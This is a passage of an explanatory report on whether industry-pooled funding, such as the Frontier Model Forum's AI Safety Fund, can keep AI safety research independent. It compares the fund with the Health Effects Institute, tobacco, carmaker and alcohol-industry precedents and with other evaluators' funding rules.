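The vehicle makers would not have wanted this result. The caveats about sulfur dioxide and neighbouring cities gave critics some grounds for objection, but the main finding supported the science behind a costly standard. The companies all disliked it for the same reason, and no car maker stood to gain on another from evidence that fine particles kill people. Rivalry between the funders therefore can't explain why the finding survived.

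In 2009, the institute also published an extended analysis of the American Cancer Society data, which confirmed the risk and suggested that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels Below Current* (2022) reports that a later study of 68.5 million older Americans found a higher risk of death even where the air met the national standards. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study which found that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced harm to newborns. The same report still lists nineteen makers of vehicles and engines as sponsors of the research programme.

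### The institute's funding as of 2026

The institute's income was $13.25 million in the year to June 2025, the latest covered by its published accounts. That is more than the total the AI Safety Fund announced for its whole existence.

| Income, year to 30 June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air-pollution research | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
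| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Other | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The EPA supplied about 56% of the total in 2025, but most of that money went to a newer programme on oil and gas production. The agency probably paid for less than half of the air-pollution programme, which is the real precedent for the AI Safety Fund. The exact share is unclear because oil companies help pay for the oil and gas research, and the accounts do not break down industry money by programme.

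EPA has since renewed its support, but the annual amount has fallen from about $5 million to $3 million, before adjusting for inflation. Its new grant is worth $15 million over the five years from September 2025, according to a copy of the federal award record on HigherGov, a site that tracks government spending. The agency awarded $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *EPA's Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

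### Whether the precedent fits a fund without public money

Half of the institute's core money was public when it carried out the reanalysis, whereas the AI Safety Fund is financed only by companies and philanthropists. This difference is serious because EPA, though not neutral, had an interest opposed to the vehicle makers'. It had based a national standard on the disputed studies and would have been embarrassed if they had been discredited. Each side had to accept the members of the board, so neither could fill it with allies. The AI companies have no co-funder known to hold comparable power. The philanthropic partners come closest, but the only one whose contribution has been disclosed gave less than a tenth of the total, and none of the founding documents gives them a veto.

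The law also mattered, because the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to find out how their emissions affected people's health. A company that left the institute would still have needed the research. The AI companies, by contrast, set up their fund partly to fulfil a voluntary commitment.

A defender of the fund could answer that the institute's rules, not public money by itself, kept the sponsors' employees off the committees and got the unwelcome findings into print, and that a private fund could adopt the same rules. It could also give half the seats on its board to people who would rather see a dangerous model exposed than sold. This is a good answer, but it relies on opposing interests and strict rules, neither of which follows from having four AI companies pay instead of one. The institute's record is good evidence that an industry can help pay for research that goes against it,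 but much weaker evidence that it could do so without an opponent among the funders.

The cut in EPA's grant may eventually help tell these explanations apart. If the institute keeps publishing findings that the vehicle makers dislike as the public share of its funding shrinks, its rules probably matter more than the balance between its sponsors. The new grant began only in September 2025, and most of the studies it pays for won't have results for years.

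## The case that pooling leaves the industry's common interest in place

Unlike the Health Effects Institute, the AI Safety Fund has no funder known to have interests opposed to the industry's. A sceptic would argue that pooling money from rival companies therefore offsets only the interests on which they differ, and leaves the ones they share. If all four companies would prefer not to see findings that lead to expensive rules, having four funders instead of one does not weaken that preference.

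### Critics of AI-industry funding

Most published criticism of this kind concerns AI companies' research money in general, but ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* mentions the AI Safety Fund by name. ARM Fund, which funds AI safety research itself, argued that AI companies have reason to prefer solutions that improve their own finances, and that researchers at universities and non-profits therefore need another source of money. It was also asking for donations, so it stood to gain from the argument.

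Before the fund existed, Abdalla and Abdalla published a longer critique, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), comparing how large technology companies pay for academic research with how tobacco companies once did. Their list of technology companies included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 had received money directly from a company on the list. When they also counted past jobs and money for graduate study, 32 had a financial tie.

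Abdalla and Abdalla counted how many professors had taken company money, but did not test whether the funded professors wrote more favorably about the companies. Ethics researchers were only slightly more likely than computer science professors in general to have taken the money directly (58% against 52%), so the companies may simply have been funding computer science in general.

Their account of how influence works is more useful here because it applies even if no one behaves badly. A researcher who needs a grant will adjust her proposal to suit the people who award it. If those people have a narrow idea of the problem, they will tend to choose proposals that share it, and they may sincerely think they are picking the best science. Four companies that agree on what makes a good safety question would be just as likely to have this effect as one company.

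Abdalla and Abdalla also discussed the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and work out best practices. Some of the civil-society groups that joined came to regret it. One complaint was that non-profits had no power in the partnership and that their membership mainly made it look legitimate. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left in 2020 because it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes. The critics thought that the companies as a group had too much power, not that one company was gaining an advantage over another, and this is the sceptic's point about pooling. But the partnership was not a research fund, so its history is weak evidence about whether companies would distort findings.

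### An illustration with invented numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows what pooling could and could not do. The numbers below are made up, and none of them estimates real bias.

Suppose each company wants research results tilted in its favour by some number of points. That number is the sum of a shared 10 points and a company-specific amount, which averages 0 across companies with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose also that influence is proportional to money, so a pool's tilt is the average of the tilts its funders want, weighted by how much each pays.

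A single payer then gives an average tilt of 10 with a spread of 8. With four equal payers, the shared part is still 10, but the firm-specific parts partly cancel out. Averaging *n* independent amounts divides the spread by √*n*, so it falls to 8 ÷ √4 = 4. If philanthropies that want no tilt supply 20% of the money, the average tilt falls to 8 and the spread to 3.2.

| Who pays | Average tilt | Spread |
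|---|---|---|
| One company | 10 | 8 |
| Four companies, equal shares | 10 | 4 |
| One hundred companies, equal shares | 10 | 0.8 |
| Four companies 80%, philanthropies 20% | 8 | 3.2 |
| Four companies 50%, philanthropies 50% | 5 | 2 |

Adding companies never lowers the average. Only money from someone who does not share the industry's interest does that.

Pooling also makes the tilt more predictable, which isn't always good. If the firm-specific amounts follow a bell curve, a company acting alone would want results tilted against the industry about one time in ten. It might, for example, favour strict rules that its rivals could not afford to follow. With a pool of four companies, the overall tilt would be against the industry less than one time in a hundred, because the other three would usually outweigh the unusual one.

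The result depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong for the AI Safety Fund:

- The companies pay equal shares. If one paid 70% and the others 10% each, the spread would be 5.8 instead of 4. The real shares are unknown.
- Their firm-specific interests are independent. The investments that tie some of the companies together make this doubtful. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of companies, the spread would be 6.3.
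- Philanthropies want no tilt. Gizmodo remarked when the fund was announced that its philanthropic partners also promote AI. A donor who fears AI could instead pull the average below the figures in the table.
- Influence is proportional to money. Companies that would hesitate to press a researcher on their own might do so through a trade association, and then the pool could be worse than a single payer. Strict rules could also remove most of the influence, whoever pays.
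- The shared amount is large and favours the industry. The sceptic's whole case depends on this, and the arithmetic can't establish it.

A comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* argued that some industry bodies are cheap publicity and others are powerful and independent, so we can infer little from the fact that one exists. Three older cases give some idea of what a shared interest can do.

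### The Council for Tobacco Research

By the early 1950s, scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies set up a joint research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had convinced the executives that supporting science would be better than shunning it, because they could also use research to create doubt.

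The Council looked independent because distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board and its grants went to university researchers. In 1986 it said it had given more than $130 million to independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this research was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco.

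The tobacco companies got what they wanted by choosing which projects to fund. Lawyers usually controlled the funding and refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive or smoking is dangerous. They preferred basic cancer research that left tobacco out. They also looked for studies that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. The companies then used the grants to defend themselves. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors heard which universities and medical schools the Council had supported.

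Much of this became public only when litigation forced the companies to release their documents. A 1998 settlement dissolved the Council and two related bodies, and a 2006 verdict banned US tobacco companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

Competition between cigarette makers did not protect the public, because none of them wanted anyone to prove that smoking kills. Checking the published papers for errors would not have revealed the problem either, because the grantees could do sound work on the questions the lawyers allowed. The best evidence was in the proposals the Council turned down, and funders rarely publish those.

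### The carmakers' joint work on pollution

In 1953, American carmakers agreed to study vehicle pollution through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Two years later they signed an agreement to share patents on pollution-control equipment. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the government had encouraged them to cooperate.

The court papers give no total for the companies' spending on the joint work, and the companies may have had no common fund. An appendix to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) lists the technical reports they exchanged. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and others wrote many of these reports and presented them to shared panels on subjects such as exhaust measurement. The companies seem to have pooled their findings and plans more than their money.

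In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest companies under antitrust law. The following year fifteen states made similar allegations in State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the companies had agreed to:

- do all their research on pollution control without competing
- assess outside inventors' patents jointly
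- install new equipment only on a date they had all accepted
- restrict publicity about the research.

One dispute concerned a device, costing the buyer $5 to $10, that fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. The companies fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models, but the government said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. The states added that some manufacturers had been willing to go first. The government also said that executives had called new exhaust controls for all 1966 models technologically impossible, and that the car companies introduced them only after companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

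If the allegations were true, cooperation removed the main benefit of having rivals, the chance that one will break with the others. But no court ever decided whether they were true. An eighteen-month grand jury investigation ended without an indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage the kind of joint work the government wanted. In October 1969 the companies settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, without admitting to breaking the law.

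Later lawsuits also left open whether the carmakers had conspired. In an early ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court noted that the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), an appeals court eventually upheld the dismissal of the claims because antitrust law did not provide the remedies the plaintiffs sought, such as refitting old cars.

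The 1969 settlement decree barred the car companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The 1982 version still prohibited agreements to delay equipment but expressly permitted lawful joint research. The government worried that companies might use joint research to coordinate their products and their dealings with regulators. That concern applies more to the Frontier Model Forum itself, where AI companies meet as members, than to its grants to outsiders.

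### The alcohol trial

The most recent case is also the closest in form to the AI Safety Fund, because rival companies paid for outside research through an intermediary. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was meant to test whether having one drink a day rather than none changes the risk of heart disease and diabetes. An institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, supported the trial. About two thirds of its planned $100 million cost was to come from five drinks companies: Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. They gave the money through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, which raises private donations for the agency.

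Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, analysed emails that NIH published after the trial collapsed. They found that the trial's researchers initiated contact with the industry, approaching Diageo in 2013. Trade associations then joined the discussions, and an industry body, the International Center for Alcohol Policies, collected the producers' comments on the trial's design. Eleven companies took part in these talks, more than twice as many as paid for the trial.

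The companies asked about almost everything that could affect the result, including the number of participants, whether to count breast cancer as an outcome, and whether to exclude women with a family history of it. They also discussed how the researchers would communicate bad results. One executive suggested narrowing the age range. A researcher reassured the companies that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

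Both kinds of interest appear in the emails. The companies discussed putting trial sites in countries that mattered to a particular company, a firm-specific interest. They also discussed letting participants choose their own type of drink, which favours neither brewers nor distillers. But no drinks company wanted the trial to find more cancer, and reviewers commissioned by NIH concluded that it had too few patients and too short a follow-up to assess cancer properly. Its main combined outcome also left out heart failure. The trial could therefore have "show[n] benefits while missing harms".

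NIH ended the trial in June 2018. Anheuser-Busch InBev had withdrawn earlier that month. By the time it ended, the trial had enrolled 105 people and spent $4 million of public money, according to Medical Brief, and $11.8 million in private donations, according to Healio (2018). The task force reviewing the trial doubted that anyone could have believed or acted on its results, as PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) reported.

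The researchers have defended the integrity of their decisions, and since the trial never produced results, nobody can show that they would have been wrong. The objection is to how the companies came to support the trial. Mitchell and colleagues argue that officials and researchers, who needed the money, helped create the bias by persuading the companies that its design suited their interests.

Public money did little to dilute the industry's interest, because the officials who represented the public payer expected the same favourable result as the companies, and some of them were trying to secure the donations. By the earlier arithmetic, a neutral payer supplying a third of the budget would have cut a shared tilt from 10 to 6.7. A payer's money offers much protection only if the payer wants something different from the industry or has no preference about the result.

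Passing the money through a foundation didn't protect the alcohol trial either, because the companies had influenced the design before their money reached the foundation. NIH (2018) said the reviews had found no problem with its agreement with the foundation. Abdalla and Abdalla had suggested, as one possible compromise, that companies could give only to national funding bodies or university departments, not to individual researchers. The alcohol trial's funding came close to that arrangement, and the trial still failed. NIH has since decided that it must make the final decisions on trial design and data analysis itself, and it now asks staff for more detail about their contacts with potential donors.

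### Whether AI companies also share an interest in the truth

The tobacco companies had little to gain from accurate public research on smoking, but AI companies have reasons to want accurate research on biological risk. If someone started a pandemic with help from one company's model, it would be a disaster for the others too, and governments would probably regulate all of them afterwards. A company that overestimates the risk also loses, because it will block useful requests from biologists who pay for the product. The companies' shared tilt might therefore be much smaller than 10, and on some questions close to 0. The fund's support for a virology benchmark with unwelcome results is consistent with this.

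This is a serious reply, but a company can want to know the truth without wanting to publish it. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the tobacco companies privately accepted the evidence on lung cancer while they paid to make the public doubt it. An AI company could likewise want an accurate measure of its model's dangers for its own staff and a vaguer one for legislators. The companies' common interest in accuracy therefore gives them more reason to fund careful work than to make it public.

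Governments have also trusted, perhaps mistakenly, that an industry shares their goals. Around 1970, the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the institute assumed that the manufacturers wanted safer products and had expertise it lacked. The same companies were still financing the Council for Tobacco Research.

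None of the three cases closely matches the AI Safety Fund. Tobacco's harms were far better established than the biological risks of AI models are now, and cigarettes offered nothing like the benefits that AI may bring to medicine. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that most people probably think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that they can't prove intent to influence academics without internal documents. The carmakers were mostly sharing their own engineering. The drinks companies discussed a particular study before they paid for it, whereas the AI companies announced their money months before the fund made its first grants. The AI companies may still have had a say in how the money was spent.

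The cases are also a biased sample. They are well known because they ended in court or scandal, and a joint fund that worked well would attract less attention. They show that a shared interest can persist after companies pool their money, but not how often it does.

The tobacco lawyers and the drinks companies had their influence before there were any results, when people were choosing projects and designing the trial, which suggests looking for industry influence at those stages. An unwelcome finding from an AI Safety Fund grantee is therefore only partial evidence of independence, because the fund had already agreed to support the project.

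## The case that rules matter more than the number of payers

The drinks companies in the alcohol trial influenced its design before they paid for it, although there were five of them and their money went through a foundation. This is consistent with the third view of the AI Safety Fund, that independence depends on who picks the projects, who may publish, what the fund discloses and whether a payer can take its money back.

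Suppose a single company gives $10 million that it can't reclaim, lets outside scientists choose the projects, and gives the grantees a written right to publish. Suppose four other companies pay into a pool year by year, have their own staff score the applications, and comment on drafts. The pool has more payers, but the single company has fewer chances to interfere. Nemesys Insights' unfavourable figures on Amazon's Nova Premier are a little real evidence that work on one developer's model can be frank.

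With the invented numbers used earlier, strict rules that blocked 90% of a single company's influence would cut its average tilt from 10 to 1 and its spread from 8 to 0.8. Rules that blocked more than half would leave it with a smaller tilt and spread than a pool of four without rules. The same rules would improve the pool too, so the example doesn't count against pooling, but it shows that a fund with several payers and weak rules could be worse than one company with good rules.

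### Six tests for any fund

The past cases suggest what the rules should cover. So does *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that outside experts use confidential information to inspect AI companies' safety practices. Several of its safeguards for auditors also apply to grantees.

1. Who chooses the projects? The final decision should belong to people who don't work for a payer, and no payer should have a veto. The tobacco companies' lawyers had little need to tamper with results, because they had already refused the proposals most likely to hurt their clients.
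2. Who decides what to measure? Companies know their models well, so it would be wasteful to ban them from commenting. The researchers still need the last word. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has selected.
3. Who can stop or delay publication? Researchers need a written right to publish. In biology there has to be an exception for details that could help an attacker, but someone other than the payer should apply it, and by a deadline. Companies can reasonably ask for corrections of fact, as long as they can't change the conclusions.
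4. What does the fund disclose? It should publish what each payer gave, who received how much, and what ties the selectors have. The number and subjects of rejected proposals would help too. Without this information, outsiders can't check the answers to the other questions.
5. Can a payer withdraw its money? A company that pays in instalments can make a grantee cautious without ever threatening anyone. Payment in advance removes this pressure for the current grant, though not for the next one.
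6. What personal ties do the decision-makers and researchers have? Someone may own shares in a paying company or hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction.

Some of these tests matter more than others. Full disclosure can't make up for a payer's power to suppress a result, although it would let readers know that the payer has that power. A fund could pass all six tests and still have grantees who soften their wording because they want another grant.

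A harder problem is that payers usually write the rules and can change them. A company acting alone could drop its outside panel after one embarrassing study, but in a pool it would have to persuade the others first. The number of payers may therefore matter, because having more of them makes good rules harder to abandon, but only while at least one payer wants to keep those rules.

### The Alignment Project

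The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government's science department, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and does not fund biosecurity. It is a useful comparison with the AI Safety Fund because Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences support both, so the main difference is who runs them.

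The project's other backers include Amazon Web Services, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and several charities and investors. Total funding had passed £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the British government announced the first 60 projects in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of this, £5.6 million ($7.5 million), which is nearly three quarters of the total that the AI Safety Fund announced from all its payers.

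AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the selection process for the first round. Applicants submit a short outline, which AISI judges on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Those who pass spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor". A panel that excludes the applicant's sponsor then assesses the full application. Each funder can also "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decision.

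AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. AISI therefore eliminated about seven in eight applications at the outline stage, before the stage at which, under the guidance, funders would score proposals.

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the project to support more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. This is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI joined after the process had begun. Its assurance doesn't cover Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which had backed the project since its launch. When AISI announced the winners, it did not mention whether any company had scored applications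 or how much such scores counted.

| Test | Published evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | AISI ran the process with outside experts, but funders could score full applications | Mostly met |
| Choice of measures | AISI set the research priorities and helped applicants refine their proposals | Probably met |
| Publication | The guidance has no clause on the right to publish | Unknown |
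| Disclosure | AISI names the payers and the grantees, but the announcements give an individual amount only for OpenAI | Partly met |
| Withdrawal of money | AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears as they report on agreed milestones; its terms with the companies are not in the guidance | Unknown |
| Personal ties | AISI names its advisers, some of whom have ties to payers or grantees | Partly met |

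AISI pays grantees in arrears, so it, rather than a company, has the most direct hold over them. This makes grantees more independent of the industry, but a small research group may struggle to cover a month's salaries before the money arrives. AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The advisers' ties are harder to judge. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the grants, and AISI did not explain in its announcement how it had dealt with this connection. AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing who receives grants. The project also offers grantees the chance of investment from its private funders, which could give a funder a financial stake in the people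 it supports.

The Alignment Project does well on selection, but its published documents don't settle whether grantees have the right to publish. It has also had an easier task than a biosecurity fund. Many of its grants are for work in mathematics, learning theory and economics, which is unlikely to produce a bad score for a named product, so the companies have less reason to interfere. We would learn more about whether the rules work if AISI applied them to tests of whether GPT or Claude could help a novice grow a virus.

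### Evaluators who refuse developers' money

Some researchers think no rules can make a developer's money safe to accept. The best-known example is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and assesses the risks. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and says on its website that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

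Even METR has ties to the industry. Developers give it access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. METR needs both for its evaluations, and a company could withdraw either. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Its donors also include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, two of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic partners, and it receives money from AISI.

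Refusing the companies' money also makes hiring harder. METR has to judge increasingly complicated arguments about how developers train and protect their models. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explained that this means hiring people who might otherwise work for those developers. METR must compete with the developers' salaries while relying on donations. If everyone in the field followed METR's policy, the field would probably be more independent but much smaller.

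Other organisations have different rules on company money. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, charges developers for its services because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. METR, by contrast, treats unpaid work as a safeguard. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that most of its money comes from grants and donations, but that it also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google. Epoch publishes the questions it asks itself before accepting such work.

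Grantees can disclose some of the information that funds leave out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, lists its donors by size of contribution in its *Funding Policy*. The AI Safety Fund appears in the $200,000 to $499,999 band. The Frontier Model Forum discloses less about the size of this grant than CSET does.

### Standards for independent evaluators

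There is no settled standard for how independent an evaluator must be. The main organisation trying to write one is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI aims to end the practice of AI companies auditing their own safety.

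Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually give outside assessors access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. The paper's proposed remedies include compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they inspect. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that carry out evaluations, so they might gain from a bigger market for audits, though they would also have to follow the stricter rules.

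AVERI's funding policy is less strict than METR's. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its donors include several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no executives, and that no donor provides more than half of its money. Five developers have also offered it free use of their models.

AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, and some of its staff helped write the group's first standard, AEF-1. Brundage called AEF-1 a great start but only an early "bronze standard", and wants a more detailed one that would settle questions such as when auditors may see information about a model's training. Conflict-of-interest rules are still to be worked out. AVERI offers them as a possible project, along with plans for governing and expanding the evaluators' group, in MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a page for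 applicants to a research training programme.

Official guidance has concentrated on methods. NAAIMES, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The paper covers how to choose a benchmark, get the best performance out of a model and find errors in the test, but has no section on who should pay the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum has likewise written that outside assessments may add "robust methodological independence", but an evaluator with that independence can still depend on the company for next year's income.

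### The case for a levy or public money

If payers have influence because they can stop paying, a direct solution is to take away that choice. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) came close to proposing this in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They wanted each leading developer to contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. A company at the bottom of that range would pay about as much as the AI Safety Fund's announced total.

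The fund, rather than the companies, would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie compared the present arrangements to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. To prevent a similar failure, they proposed rotating the assessors assigned to each company, giving assessors a protected way to report interference, and punishing companies that retaliate. An independent non-profit would run the fund. They suggested the Forum start by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and cited Meridian's management of it as a precedent, although Meridian had announced its closure the month before.

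Their plan was voluntary, so a company could still refuse to join, or join and later leave. A compulsory levy would prevent this. If a law set the rate and a public body collected the money, no developer could cut its payment after a bad result or benefit from research that only its rivals had financed. The budget would also grow with the industry. General taxation would go further, since the money would no longer come specifically from the companies under study. The Health Effects Institute offers some support for compulsion, because it arose from carmakers' legal duty to study their emissions.

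A levy would not settle who chooses the research, however, and researchers would still need access to the models. A government that hopes AI will raise productivity also has some reason to prefer reassuring research, much as the companies do. Kanishka Narayan, the British science minister responsible for AI, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the Alignment Project's first grants. But a government would also have to answer to voters after a disaster, which gives it a stronger reason to hear about dangers than most companies have.

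Official priorities can change too. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a focus on innovation and adoption. The international network behind the evaluation guidance also dropped "safety" from its name. According to a recruitment notice in AISI's *The Alignment Project*, AISI has priority access to leading models and employs senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This access and expertise make it better at its work but also give it reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

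Public money may also be too scarce or unreliable. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the Alignment Project's £27 million a rounding error compared with spending on AI development. The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. A levy would depend less on annual budget decisions, provided the government didn't spend the proceeds on something else.

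Brundage and colleagues favour having private auditors do the inspections and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" supervise them, with the power to revoke their accreditation. The non-profit would be modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. The government would have final approval of the standards, and the non-profit could pay more than a government agency to attract technical staff. Applied to research grants, this arrangement would give someone other than the payers the power to enforce a fund's rules, which neither pooling nor a company's own promises can provide.

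## Who chose the grantees, before and after the outside administrator closed

Meridian was in charge when the AI Safety Fund chose its first 12 grantees. The Forum had taken over by the second round of awards. Neither organisation has published the names of the people who judged the proposals.

### Meridian and Meridian Prime

Meridian was a non-profit consultancy that began work in 1997. By its own account (Meridian Institute, 2025), it brought organisations together to work on problems such as climate change, food systems and public health. It also acted as a fiscal sponsor, taking on the financial and legal duties of projects that had no legal status of their own. Its staff included specialists in resolving conflicts. This background was good preparation for running a fair process, but Meridian probably still needed help to tell a good virology benchmark from a bad one.

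In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum called Meridian Prime the fund's "independent administrator" and, a few lines later, gave that role to the Meridian Institute. The calls for proposals named only Meridian Prime. Neither the Forum nor Meridian explained whether Meridian Prime was a separate legal body or another name for the institute. It is therefore unclear who signed the grant agreements and whose tax filings should list the grants.

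The Meridian Institute had some ties to the companies. When the fund began, it called the Forum its partner and referred readers to the Forum for future news. It was also a consultancy that depended on contracts, and by 2025 it was short of them. An administrator in financial trouble has a reason to keep its clients happy. There's no evidence that Meridian let the companies pick grantees, but its independence was never as well protected as that of the Health Effects Institute's research committee.

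### The advisory committee

The founders promised an advisory committee of outside experts, company experts and grantmakers. No list of its members has turned up, nor has any document showing how many seats each group had or what the committee could decide. The founders said only that it would support Meridian, which could mean commenting on strategy once a year or scoring every proposal.

In the early announcements, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board to guide its own strategy and priorities, and a day later the Meridian Institute promised one for the fund in nearly the same words. This may have been a copying mistake, or there may have been plans for two boards. The only later reference to the fund's committee is in the Forum's April 2024 notice, which gave it a role in considering further ways to share the grantees' work but did not mention a role in choosing the grantees.

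One small clue suggests that Meridian planned a more formal review. The biosecurity call from Meridian Prime has a page header left over from another document, a May 2024 draft of the fund's terms of reference for a technical review. Terms of reference usually set out who sits on a body and what it may do, so Meridian was probably writing rules for its reviewers six months before it opened the second round. The call refers only to "our grant evaluators", who could have been committee members, Meridian's staff or outside scientists.

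The committee was supposed to include experts from the four companies. If those experts scored proposals, they helped decide who would test their employers' models. They had much less influence if they only answered technical questions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted in *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* that it had wrongly told some participants that its advisory panel could approve or veto grants. It corrected the mistake, explaining that the panel's opinions were not binding and that the fund typically shares the number of positive and negative opinions on a grant. The AI Safety Fund has not published anything comparable.

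### How the two rounds worked

Researchers could not apply for grants in the first round; the fund approached them itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), 12 recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. Whoever drew up the list of people to approach therefore had most of the power in this round. Neither Meridian nor the Forum has published how they made that list.

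The second round was more open. Meridian Prime published its biosecurity call on 18 November 2024, took questions for a week, promised answers by 9 December, and set a deadline of 20 January 2025. It planned to fund 8 to 10 projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity together, at $350,000 to $600,000 each, and would consider more if the proposals were good enough. Evaluators were to judge them on eight criteria:

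- impact
- feasibility
- relevance
- plans for peer review
- technical qualifications
- ethics
- equity
- accessibility

The call gave no weights for these criteria and no passing score, so the evaluators had a lot of discretion. Meridian Prime's separate call on AI agents and synthetic content closed on 31 January. It used the same eight headings but capped budgets at $500,000.

Both calls stated that the fund was independent of its funders and would not reject proposals because the applicants had criticised those funders. The promise not to penalise critics is useful, but someone who keeps it can still have a stake in which projects go ahead.

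Both calls linked to the fund's conflict-of-interest policy, but no copy of it has been found. Each call lists the policy among the conditions that applicants had to meet, so it must have covered applicants, perhaps by excluding people who worked for a funder. It's unclear whether it also covered the evaluators and the advisory committee. A rule that kept a Google employee from applying for a grant would do little for independence if another Google employee could score the applications.

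### Meridian's closure

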